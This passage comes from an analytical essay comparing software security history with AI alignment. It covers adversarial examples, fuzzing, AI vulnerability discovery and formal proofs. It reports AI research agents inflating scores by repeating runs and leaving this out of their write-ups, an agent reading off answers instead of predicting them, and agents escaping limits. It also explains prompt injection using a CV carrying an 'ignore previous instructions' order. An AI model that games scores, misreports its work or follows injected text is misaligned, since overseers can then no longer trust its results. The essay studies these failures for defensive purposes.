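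He put the number of papers on adversarial examples at more than 9,000 in ten years. His own list of them had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. Researchers there have continued the list, using software to pick out likely papers, and had added 2,806 by 1 September 2026. The list covers both attacks and defences, so it measures effort rather than the number of failures.

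Carlini also looked at the field's best results, since one bad paper is weak evidence about a whole field. The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks. *Robust accuracy* is the share of these photographs that a classifier still labels correctly under a standard set of attacks. In 2020 the best robust accuracy was rising steadily enough to project about 90% by the time of his talk, roughly four years later, but it levelled off.

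These scores have risen a little since. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) raised the record from 71% to 74%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reported that the best of the 98 defended models in the main public ranking scored 75.28% in July 2026. The newest of those models dates from 2024, so progress may have slowed partly because researchers turned to language models.

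Image classifiers were already nearly perfect on unaltered images in 2019, when the record accuracy was 99.37%. The best undefended classifier now gets 99.5% right. Yet in Bunzel's survey, seven years after the 2019 record, even the best defended classifier failed on about a quarter of the images under attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* had made the general point in 2019 that robustness is a separate measure of progress from performance.

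Making models robust also lowers their accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, the ten most robust models scored on average about six percentage points below the best undefended one. On ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection, the gap was 13 points. A customer who never expects an attack would see more everyday mistakes from a robust model, much as agencies found Orange Book systems slow and limited.

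A target of 100% was never realistic, because the attack changed some images so much that the original label no longer fitted. Bartoldson and colleagues showed attacked images to a small group of people and estimated that humans would get about 90% right. The best classifier gets about 75% right, so it is about 15 points short of human performance. They also estimated that closing the gap with existing methods and more computing power would take 25,000 advanced chips about 3,000 years, though better methods could change that estimate.

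*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a geometric explanation for the slow progress. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. The pictures that people recognise as cats vary in only about 20 independent ways, but the images that an undefended network confidently labels "cat" vary in about 3,060, and many of them look like random noise to a person. These images fill so much of the space of possible pictures that almost any photograph is close to one the network would call a cat. Across 18 networks, those whose categories varied in fewer ways were more robust, though this correlation does not prove the cause. If the explanation is right, correcting individual images is as unlikely to succeed as Brian's search.

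Salvatore and colleagues also point out that every published robust accuracy score is an upper limit, because someone may later invent a stronger attack. Herley's asymmetry applies here too, since a new attack can lower a classifier's score but no number of failed attacks can confirm it.

### What carries over to alignment

Carlini told the alignment researchers that their problem was harder than his, though he admitted he was among those in the room who knew least about it. An image classifier has a simple objective, to give the picture its original label. But nobody has a formula that equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. Even that formula would not be enough, because developers improve a model in small steps and need a score that rises slightly when the model gets slightly better.

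Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make a similar case in *Position* about protecting language models from misuse. Researchers often ask a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. A defence that uses a similar model as a filter can score almost perfectly because it makes the same mistakes as the judge. A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, so testers must also measure usefulness, which has no agreed definition. Companies sometimes change their models without saying so, which can make it impossible for other researchers to repeat a test.

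Automated testing also worked less well on language models than on image classifiers. According to Rando and colleagues, people still found worse failures than automated methods did. This makes Anderson's observation that different testers find different bugs more important, because people search where their experience leads them. For example, some of OpenAI's expert testers sensed a problem with the flattering version of GPT-4o that the standard tests had missed.

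Passing a test provides some information about alignment. If a model completes *n* randomly chosen tasks without misbehaving, its developer can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 3/n of such tasks. A million clean tests put the rate below about three in a million, which would still allow 3,000 failures in a billion tasks. To rule out a rate of one in ten million, the developer would need about 30 million clean tests. These figures assume that the tests resemble real work and that the model behaves the same when it recognises a test.

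The CoinRun experiment shows how testing can miss a fault when the tests do not resemble later use. As long as the coin was at the end of the level, no number of successful runs could have revealed that the AI was heading for the end and not the coin. Once someone thought of moving the coin, the fault was obvious. A wrong goal may be easier to deal with than a million separate bugs, because it can show up in many situations at once and a developer who discovers it might correct the behavior in all of them by retraining the model. It is an open question whether misalignment in advanced systems is more like one wrong goal or many small faults, and Anderson's arithmetic applies much better to the latter.

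Herley's argument also applies to pessimists about AI. No period of good behaviour can disprove the forecast that every AI built without a certain safeguard will eventually turn on its makers. To make the forecast testable, the pessimist would have to say what will happen, under what conditions and by when.

Carlini's reason for testing against adversaries was to estimate the worst case. If an attacker cannot make a model deceive its user, the model is unlikely to do so by chance. But a model that a determined attacker can fool may still behave well for everyone else, so resistance to attack could be sufficient for alignment without being necessary. Carlini advised his audience to choose a problem that did not require solving adversarial examples first. How far they can follow this advice depends on whether alignment has an adversary.

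He also conceded that language models might be easier to defend than image classifiers. An image can have a million numbers, and an attacker can change each one by any small amount. A text might have a thousand words, each chosen from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 pieces, so an attacker has far fewer possible changes to try. But he worried that nobody would be able to tell when a defence had succeeded. He could find out in two days whether a new defence for an image classifier worked, and he did not think anyone could do the same for a language model.

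## What happens when computing power can find flaws

Both human experts and automated tools search ordinary software for flaws. In *fuzzing*, a testing program called a fuzzer feeds another program huge numbers of random inputs and records which ones crash it. A crash often points to a vulnerability, such as a buffer overflow. By 2020, Google's fuzzing ran on more than 25,000 machines and had found about 16,000 bugs in Chrome and another 11,000 in over 160 open-source projects.

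If machines can do Brian's testing for him, he could try buying more of them. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) measured what he would gain from the extra machines.

### The price of the next flaw

Böhme and Falk ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They estimated the effect of adding machines by rescaling the times they had recorded. Halving every time, for example, shows what a fuzzer twice as fast would have found. Real machines lose some time to coordination, so a real search would need more processor time than these results suggest.

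In a set of 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, 512 machines would find in under a minute the same flaws that one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. But each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of additional flaws in the same time, so finding linearly more flaws took exponentially more machines.

The reason is that some flaws are much harder to trigger than others. If a random input triggers flaw *i* with probability pᵢ, the average number of flaws found after *n* inputs is

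Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Suppose one input in a million triggers each of three flaws, one in ten million triggers each of another three, and so on. Then each tenfold increase in inputs tested finds about three more flaws. Under the k/t rule from IBM's mainframes, the failure rate falls as k/t, so every doubling of testing also finds the same number of new failures.

In Böhme and Falk's example, Google's 25,000 machines have stopped finding new bugs. Google then runs 100 times as many, 2.5 million, for a month, and finds and fixes five critical bugs. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need 250 million machines to find five more in a month, and might find fewer. Böhme and Falk give an attacker with 5 million machines, twice Google's number, a chance of about 15% or less of finding even one. That looks too low, since five bugs per hundredfold increase in machines is about 0.75 bugs per doubling.

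Either way, Brian is in a far better position than the one Anderson described. But this holds only if owners install the repairs, because an attacker can rediscover a known flaw with little computing power. It also holds only if the attacker uses the same kind of fuzzer as Brian. Someone with a different tool might easily find flaws that random inputs almost never trigger.

### What language models changed

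Unlike a fuzzer, a language model can read a program, guess where it might fail, and write an exploit to test the guess. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so they could search their own software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. Böhme and Falk's law applies only to running more of the same fuzzer, so an increase this large from a new tool does not contradict it.

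The new tool will presumably also run into diminishing returns. The security vendor AISLE argues in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that each improvement brings another set of hard flaws within reach, so the hardest ones stay expensive to find.

Mythos also found a weakness in the mathematical design of HAWK, a *digital signature scheme* (a method of proving who sent a message). HAWK was a candidate for an American standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Mythos found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher supervising Mythos was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

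The attack exploits a symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK's keys. Earlier researchers had proved that an efficient method of finding such a symmetry would permit an attack, but not whether such a method existed for HAWK. Two copies of the model worked on the idea, and one made it work after the other had rejected it too early. For HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, the attack reduced the work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but they would have needed keys twice as long to be as secure as intended, which would have weakened HAWK's main attraction, its efficiency. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

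Cryptography Engineering (2026), an independent blog, observed that the attack extended well-known tools that any cryptographer could have used, and involved no fundamentally new mathematics. If so, AI may find similar weaknesses in other designs that nobody has had time to examine so thoroughly.

The HAWK result was also easy to check. The attack runs in a few hours on a weakened version, and either recovers the key or does not. Anthropic's second result was harder to check. Mythos improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, in about a week and for roughly another $100,000. The attack requires the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so nobody can run it. Two researchers, who were not cryptographers, took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

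### The queue for repairs

Anthropic also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May 2026 the model had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as the model had rated them.

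Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to *maintainers*, the people who look after each project, and they had patched 75. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Many reports were recent, and maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic had probably missed some patches in its count. And maintainers, many of them volunteers, were so overloaded that some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

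In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Schneier rejected the popular belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He found it odd that almost none of the flaws had a patch, and thought it was a big problem that Anthropic withheld the details.

Later figures help test the explanation that the reports were too recent. The table covers flaws of every severity. Its May figures for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and its November column comes from the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) publishes.

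| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number waiting for a patch tripled. Even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws reported by May, about 60% of those flaws would still have been unpatched more than five months later. The 90-day window therefore explains only part of the delay. Most of the reported flaws are still unpatched, so reporting them has not yet reduced the vulnerability debt.

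Repair is faster when the people who find the flaws own the code. Mozilla fixed all 271 of its Firefox flaws. Anthropic says companies used one of its publicly available models to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and that they were this fast largely because they were working on their own software.

AI models can write patches too, but somebody still has to check that each patch removes the flaw and leaves everything else working. No single test can prove that, whereas one working exploit is enough to prove that a flaw exists.

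Owners also have reason to be careful after a patch arrives. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The update was meant to detect new attacks, not to repair a vulnerability, but a hurried patch can do the same kind of damage. Waiting can also disrupt services. In October 2026, while programmers were rushing out emergency patches for the programming language PHP, the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

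### The dispute over Glasswing's results

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (9 November 2026) compared Anthropic's 37,966 findings with the 217 marked as fixed, less than 1%. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, also counted only 15 new fixes since September, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings.

Both totals are accurate, but they are a poor measure of how often maintainers fix the flaws Anthropic reports. The 37,966 are possible flaws, most of which no human has reviewed. Anthropic had reported only 5,087 of them to maintainers, who couldn't be expected to patch the rest. According to the dashboard, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087, or about one in eight.

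The figure of 217 comes from Anthropic's public ledger, which had 7,349 entries. Each entry contains a hash of a finding, so that Anthropic can later prove what it had found without revealing the flaw now. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that an entry shows only the hash and a date until Anthropic has notified the maintainer. The project's name and the type of flaw stay hidden until the disclosure window closes. VulnCheck's description of all 7,349 as "made public" is therefore misleading.

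The ledger also leaves out most of the unreviewed candidates. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that it omits flaws that partners find and fix in their own products, so it excludes Mozilla's 271 fixes. Cornelißen reports that 217 of the 629 patched flaws have the status "fixed" in the ledger. Anthropic does not fully explain why the other 412 do not. VulnCheck had noticed a mismatch in September, when the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws. The dashboard's total then rose by 208, to 629, in roughly the period for which VulnCheck counted 15.

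Some of VulnCheck's other criticisms are stronger. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of Anthropic's findings, about 17% of the total, and Anthropic said 94.2% of those were real. Anthropic asks the firms to review the most serious findings first, so the rate may not hold for the rest. The rate also counts flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service. They confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine.

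VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs it credited to Anthropic. This is weak evidence that the flaws were harmless, because attackers use few published vulnerabilities of any kind. But it is a reason not to judge the project by the number of flaws it finds.

Anthropic itself calls human review the rate-limiting step. If producing one candidate costs *c*, checking it costs *v*, and a fraction *p* of candidates are correct, the average cost of a correct one is

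(c + v) / p

Suppose one candidate in a hundred is correct and AI cuts the cost of producing each from $99 to $1. If an automatic check costs $1, the cost of a correct answer falls from $10,000 to $200. If an expert charges $1,000 for each check, the cost falls only from $109,900 to $100,100. An exploit can be checked automatically by running it, but the AES attack needed experts to check it.

### Buying alignment research

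Computing power can produce alignment research in the same way only if AI can come up with useful ideas and someone can check them easily. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the first condition on a problem in capabilities research. It gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, and asked them to invent a training technique. It compared their results with a technique that humans had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

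*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much Sol's method slowed training. Sol seems to have done this by copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved practically nothing, or 2% according to Owen's full report. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their transcripts show they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol left them out of its write-up.

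Newer models that had probably seen the human paper still did not match its results. Because this was capabilities research, the experiment gives no reason to think that AI will speed up capabilities more than alignment.

Other experiments found a similar weakness when success was harder to define. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents worked on unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) describes agents that designed algorithms and tried to prove them correct. Their best work adapted known techniques, and checking it remained the main bottleneck. Recombining known tools was enough to weaken HAWK, so a shortage of original ideas may not matter for every alignment problem.

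Two experiments on alignment itself went better. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, April 2026) describes a test of whether a weak AI model can teach a stronger one to outperform its teacher. This stands in for the problem of humans supervising an AI smarter than they are. The score was the share of the gap between the two models that the student closed. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the student could get 80% with perfect teaching, a student that reaches 75% has closed 15 of the 20 points and scores 0.75.

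Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude then worked for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. Their best method also worked on mathematics (0.94) and, less well, on programming (0.47). When Anthropic applied it to Claude Sonnet 4, using its ordinary training system, the method produced no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tried only one method this way and used a simple score to evaluate it, so the failure may not be typical.

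In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude agents ten known problems, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. The agents proposed ways to retrain small models, tried each for about half an hour on one processor, and kept those that scored well on several tests. A method failed if it significantly reduced the model's general ability. For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

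For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On the seven problems they chose, the agents beat the best human proposal after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the humans could not see their results and try again, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. But the advantage of computing power is that it makes 150 attempts cheap.

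A weaker model could also help align a slightly stronger one. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways of improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and the best resulting version scored 65% on an automated behaviour test. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet aimed directly for a high score on that test, so its training of Opus may be less effective against problems the test does not cover.

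Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by repeating a run in the hope of a lucky score, as Sol and Fable 5 had done. None of these attempts became a reported result. In the April experiment, one agent was supposed to predict whether code was correct, but instead ran the code and read off the answer. Such tricks are relatively easy to catch when there is a fixed score and a rule about how to earn it.

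### When nobody can check the answer

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the most important alignment questions have no such score. They are concerned about *scheming*, in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Developers cannot safely test for scheming by giving an advanced AI the chance to cause a catastrophe. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge what it implies about the advanced AI.

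An unreliable check spoils the advantage of generating many ideas. Suppose agents propose 1,000 alignment methods and ten of them work. A perfect check leaves those ten. A check that also passes 5% of the failures leaves about 60 methods, of which roughly 50 do not work. Generating 100,000 ideas would produce a hundred times as many of both the good methods and the bad ones. The results could be worse in practice, because training the agents to win human approval selects for mistakes that humans miss.

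Combining several tests does not necessarily solve this, because tests that share a mistaken assumption can all fail at once. In the same way, an intruder who can read a disk can find all seven keys hidden on it. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers to share more mistaken assumptions than human researchers do, since many of the AIs may be copies of one model.

Human scientists make such mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until later experiments and theory led them to abandon the idea. Physicists could recover from a wrong idea by testing it, but a developer who wrongly concludes that a powerful AI is safe may deploy it before anyone discovers the error.

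This objection is compatible with the August results. Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had tests, and say their findings may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They also expect some dangerous behaviour to appear only during work lasting several days, which would make each experiment much slower than their half-hour trials. Alignment might then keep improving but fall further behind capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

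Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways forward. Developers could train AI researchers on questions whose answers humans can check and hope that good judgement carries over to questions they can't, or they could break a hard question into parts that humans can check. The April experiment tried something like the first, and Anthropic hopes that better versions of its methods could train AI to assess research that humans struggle to judge. But someone would still need to establish that the training had worked on questions whose answers nobody knows. By contrast, anyone could check the attack on HAWK by choosing a key and seeing whether the program recovered it.

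## How some kinds of flaw were eliminated

Someone still has to repair each flaw, however quickly machines find them. A structural fix avoids this work because it stops programmers from creating that kind of flaw. Some of the oldest kinds of vulnerability have become rare where developers have adopted such fixes, which is the best evidence that security does not have to lag behind functionality.

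### Buffer overflows in Android

The oversized request that let the 1988 worm into fingerd would fail in a *memory-safe* language such as Rust. A program in such a language records the length of each block of memory and checks every position against that length. If it has set aside room for 512 characters and an attacker sends 536, it crashes at the 513th, which is a nuisance but gives the attacker no control over the computer.

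Rust's compiler also tracks which part of a program is responsible for each piece of memory, and rejects a program that might use memory after giving it up. These checks don't slow the program down, because the compiler does them before it runs. Code that deals directly with hardware sometimes can't pass them, so programmers can mark a passage "unsafe" and take responsibility for its safety themselves. About 4% of the Rust code in Android, Google's phone operating system, is marked this way.

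Google's Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code around 2019. That year, memory-safety flaws, which include buffer overflows, made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) put the share at 24% in 2024, and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that it had dropped below 20%. The number of these flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share did not fall simply because other flaws became more common.

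Google had not rewritten the old code, and most of Android was still in unsafe languages in 2024. Changing only the new code was enough because people gradually find and repair the flaws in old code. If flaws last λ years on average, the fraction left after *t* years is

e^(−t/λ)

Google uses an average flaw lifetime (λ) of 2.5 years, based on its own projects. Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws and programmers add 400 a year, just enough to replace the ones they repair. If they stop adding flaws, about 670 remain after one year, 135 after five and 18 after ten. Five-year-old code therefore has less than a seventh as many flaws per line as new code, and rewriting it would be a lot of work for a small gain. Alexopoulos and colleagues found an average lifetime of four years across many projects. At that rate, 29% of the flaws would remain after five years, a slower but still steep decline.

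This calculation covers only flaws that people eventually find, and AI models have begun to find some that everyone had missed. Removing one kind of flaw also leaves the other kinds in place. Android's monthly update for November 2026 fixed more than 200 vulnerabilities (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*). One let an attacker run code on a phone without its owner doing anything.

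The fix works extremely well, though, against the kind of flaw it targets. Vander Stoep estimates that Android's C and C++ code has had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, and its Rust code 0.2. The Rust figure comes from about 5 million lines of code with a single buffer overflow, which Google caught before release. One case is very little to base a rate on, and people have had less time to search the newer code. But even if the Rust code had ten more such flaws, its rate would be more than 400 times lower than the rate for C and C++.

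Vander Stoep found that Google's use of Rust had benefits besides security. Changes written in Rust spent about 25% less time in review than changes in C++, and programmers had to reverse medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. He compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of programmers. But the programmers were not assigned a language at random, so they may have used Rust for some of the easier jobs.

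Earlier defences against buffer overflows had mostly slowed programs down or given programmers more work. One was to run risky code in a sandbox, a walled-off area where it can do little damage. When Google's Chrome team rewrote a QR code generator in Rust, they could remove its sandbox, and it ran 20 times faster. A company in a hurry to ship has much less reason to put off this kind of security work than most other kinds.

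### Keeping text from becoming a command

A *parameterised query*, also called a prepared statement, prevents SQL injection because the database interprets the command before it receives the visitor's text. If a visitor to the library's search page types a quotation mark and an instruction to list borrowers' addresses, the database searches for a book with that title and finds none, even if the programmer did not foresee the attack.

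In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that SQL injection is now rare in websites. He credited better defaults, which followed a decade of data leaks. This seems to conflict with MITRE's 2025 ranking, which puts SQL injection second, but both may be right. MITRE counts flaws in published software, including programs that hardly anyone uses, while David C was writing about websites in general. The fix also works best when the standard tools build the query, because a programmer can still paste a visitor's text straight into a command.

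Cross-site scripting took longer to understand. In *Security Mindset*, elspood's client tried year after year to filter it out. A filter might delete the word "script", and the attacker would then find a way to run code without it.

The right fix was *output encoding*, the conversion that automatic escaping performs when a site displays a visitor's text. The encoding has to suit the place where the text will appear, because a character that is harmless in a paragraph may be dangerous inside a link. According to elspood, the software industry took a long time, and built a great many failed filters, before it understood this. Even so, elspood recommended keeping lists of known attacks, because one more example might finally make people rethink the problem.

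elspood later spent years looking for fixes that would make it impossible for a developer to introduce a given class of flaw, and found practical ones for only about 80% of web vulnerabilities. That is one practitioner's estimate, and elspood did not list the rest. They probably include flaws like the airline's rebooking rule, which the software enforced correctly. No programming language could have detected that the airline had chosen a bad rule.

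### Proving a kernel correct

The most ambitious way to eliminate flaws is to prove mathematically that a program has none of a specified kind. In 2009 a team in Australia did this for seL4, a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. seL4 is close to what the Air Force panel wanted in 1972. The team wrote a precise description of what the kernel should do, then proved that its 8,700 lines of C never do anything else. A program called a *proof assistant* checked every step.

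According to the seL4 project's own site, its proof rules out buffer overflows and several other common errors. Further proofs showed that one application cannot change or learn another's data without permission.

All this took so much work that nobody was going to verify a web browser this way. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, reports that it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a day's work and 23 lines of proof for each line of code. Changing the program afterwards also took a lot of work. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, reports that updating the proofs for one new feature took about a person-year.

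seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* also lists gaps in the proofs. They do not cover the code that starts the machine, handwritten assembly code, or the handling of the processor's caches. People check those parts by reading them. The proofs also omit *timing channels*, in which one program learns another's secret from how long an operation takes. Seventeen years after the original proof, the programme of the project's annual conference lists a talk on continuing efforts to verify protection against these channels (seL4, 2026).

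### Proofs written by AI

Proofs are hard to find but easy for a computer to check, so finding them is an ideal job for an AI that is clever but unreliable. If the AI makes a mistake, the checker rejects the proof and the AI tries again. Donaldson, who had mostly switched from formal verification to fuzzing because fuzzing worked on large programs, thinks the models of late 2025 were a sudden, large improvement.

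The clearest comparison with seL4 is *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, in which Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system written for teaching.

| | seL4 (2009) | xv6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Code verified | 8,700 lines | 6,657 lines |
| Proof | about 200,000 lines | about 1.6 million lines |
| Lines of proof per line of code | 23 | 240 |
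| Effort | 20 person-years | 102 days for two researchers and their AI agents |

If both researchers worked on all of those days, they put in about seven months of labour in total, roughly a thirty-fifth of what seL4 took. The proof is much longer in proportion to the code, but nobody has to read it. The xv6 proof includes the boot code and assembly that seL4's leaves out, and it covers a kernel running on several processors at once. Unlike seL4's, it does not rule out one program leaking data to another.

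Maintaining the proofs also became easier. Whenever Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed xv6 and recompiled it, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours. During this work, the two found 11 bugs in xv6, including some that could crash it.

Other projects also report savings. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify security software, including encryption. The human supervision cost 20 to 40 times less than comparable work by hand. Lean (2026), a presentation on a widely used proof assistant, describes a verification of part of the Move programming language that took 27 working days instead of an estimated five or six months. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), an AI turned each of two written proofs into about 2,000 lines that a computer could check, for about $140 apiece.

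Donaldson warns that a checker cannot catch a mistake in the *specification*, the statement of what the program should do. In one of Lean's examples, an AI rewrote zlib, a common program for compressing files, and proved the new version correct. The theorem is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. This guarantee is useful, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it.

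The main xv6 theorem has a similar gap. It establishes that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the computer will print nothing else, apart from certain error messages. A computer that printed nothing would satisfy the theorem, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich also ran the system to check that it worked. Philipp's agents produced some defects that the prover could not detect, which ordinary tests and human reviewers had to deal with. AI has made proofs much easier to produce, but people still have to work out what they want proved.

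### What the successes had in common

In each case, people could state precisely what must never happen and enforce that rule in one place for all the code. The fixes spread furthest where the people who had to adopt them also benefited from them.

| Flaw | What must never happen | Where developers enforce it | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflows in Android | A program uses memory outside the space set aside | The compiler, and checks as the program runs | Google, through faster reviews and fewer reversals |
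| SQL injection | A visitor's text changes the command | The interface to the database | Website owners, and programmers whose tools do the work |
| Cross-site scripting | A visitor's text runs as code | The software that builds the page | Website owners, and programmers whose tools do the work |
| Errors in the seL4 kernel | The code departs from its specification | The proof checker | Mainly military, government and industrial users with a lot to lose |

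The last column helps explain why some fixes spread slowly. SQL injection met both technical conditions from the start, yet it persisted among programmers who had little reason to prevent it. seL4 has struggled to find buyers. The seL4 paper describes a deadlock in which companies won't invest in verification without a market, the market won't grow until regulators require verification, and regulators are waiting for the technology to mature.

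Under an early draft of the operating-system standard for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, the maker of a formally verified system would have had to do extra work to produce weaker evidence than a proof, such as the results of a tool that looks for memory errors. The drafters have since accepted formal verification as a way to meet some of the requirements, though the standard is not yet final.

Four successes are a small sample, and anyone looking for common features among so few will always find some. The slow spread of two of these fixes is better evidence that incentives matter, because the technical conditions were the same before and after people adopted the fixes.

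Alignment is furthest from meeting the technical conditions. "Pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching" is clear enough in English, but nobody knows how to write it as a rule that a computer could check. There is also no obvious place to enforce such a rule. A compiler can reject a line of code that might misuse memory, but a neural network's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training, and no one can identify which of them contain a bad goal.

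AI companies have a stronger incentive to fix misalignment than software companies had to fix SQL injection, at least for misbehaviour that customers can see, but they lack a comparable remedy. If an AI company learned of one as easy to apply and as complete as the parameterised query, it would probably adopt it at once, since its customers would get a more reliable product.

### Prompt injection

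*Prompt injection* is an attack in which an AI system reads text and wrongly treats it as instructions. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a language model whether a CV meets the requirements for a job. The candidate has hidden an instruction in the CV to ignore previous instructions and approve him for interview, and the model follows it.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which a visitor's text also becomes a command. David C thinks the resemblance is dangerous because it encourages developers to expect a similar cure. A database handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can keep them apart, but a language model receives the recruiter's request and the candidate's CV as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can train the model to give more weight to the request, or mark where the CV begins and ends. Microsoft found that such marking makes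 attacks harder. But these measures only make attacks less likely to succeed, and David C sees a good chance that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

Filters have the same weakness against prompt injection as they did against cross-site scripting. A developer can block the phrase "ignore previous instructions", but an attacker can rephrase it in endless ways.

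David C's argument concerns current language models, and someone may yet build one with a separate channel for data. That model would still be harder to protect than a database. A database can look up a title without understanding it, but a model judging a CV has to interpret it and let it affect the answer. The designers would have to make sure the CV influenced the model only in the right way, which is much harder to specify than "never treat this as a command".

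In prompt injection, an outsider writes the hidden text, so it is a security problem as well as a failure to do what the user intended. It is discouraging for alignment because the intention is so simple. Everyone agrees that a job applicant should not be able to give orders to the recruiter's software, but developers still have no reliable way to prevent it.

### Candidates for a structural fix

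David C advises developers to assume that the model can be fooled and to limit what it can do. One of his rules is that a model processing information from someone should have only that person's privileges. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then be unable to open private files or send money, because the stranger can't. Ordinary software enforces the limit, so it holds even if hidden text in the email completely fools the model. Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published one of the first major designs of this kind in 2025.

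The same approach works against a model with bad goals of its own. A model without access to a company's records cannot delete them, whatever its goals. But people buy AI agents to get things done, and removing privileges makes the agents less useful. elspood eliminated buffer overflows in web applications by denying programmers direct control of memory, and doubted that AI researchers would accept comparable restrictions. Limits can also fail, as OpenAI's did when its agents broke out in July 2026. And a model can do harm through what it is allowed to do, such as giving advice or writing code that people run.

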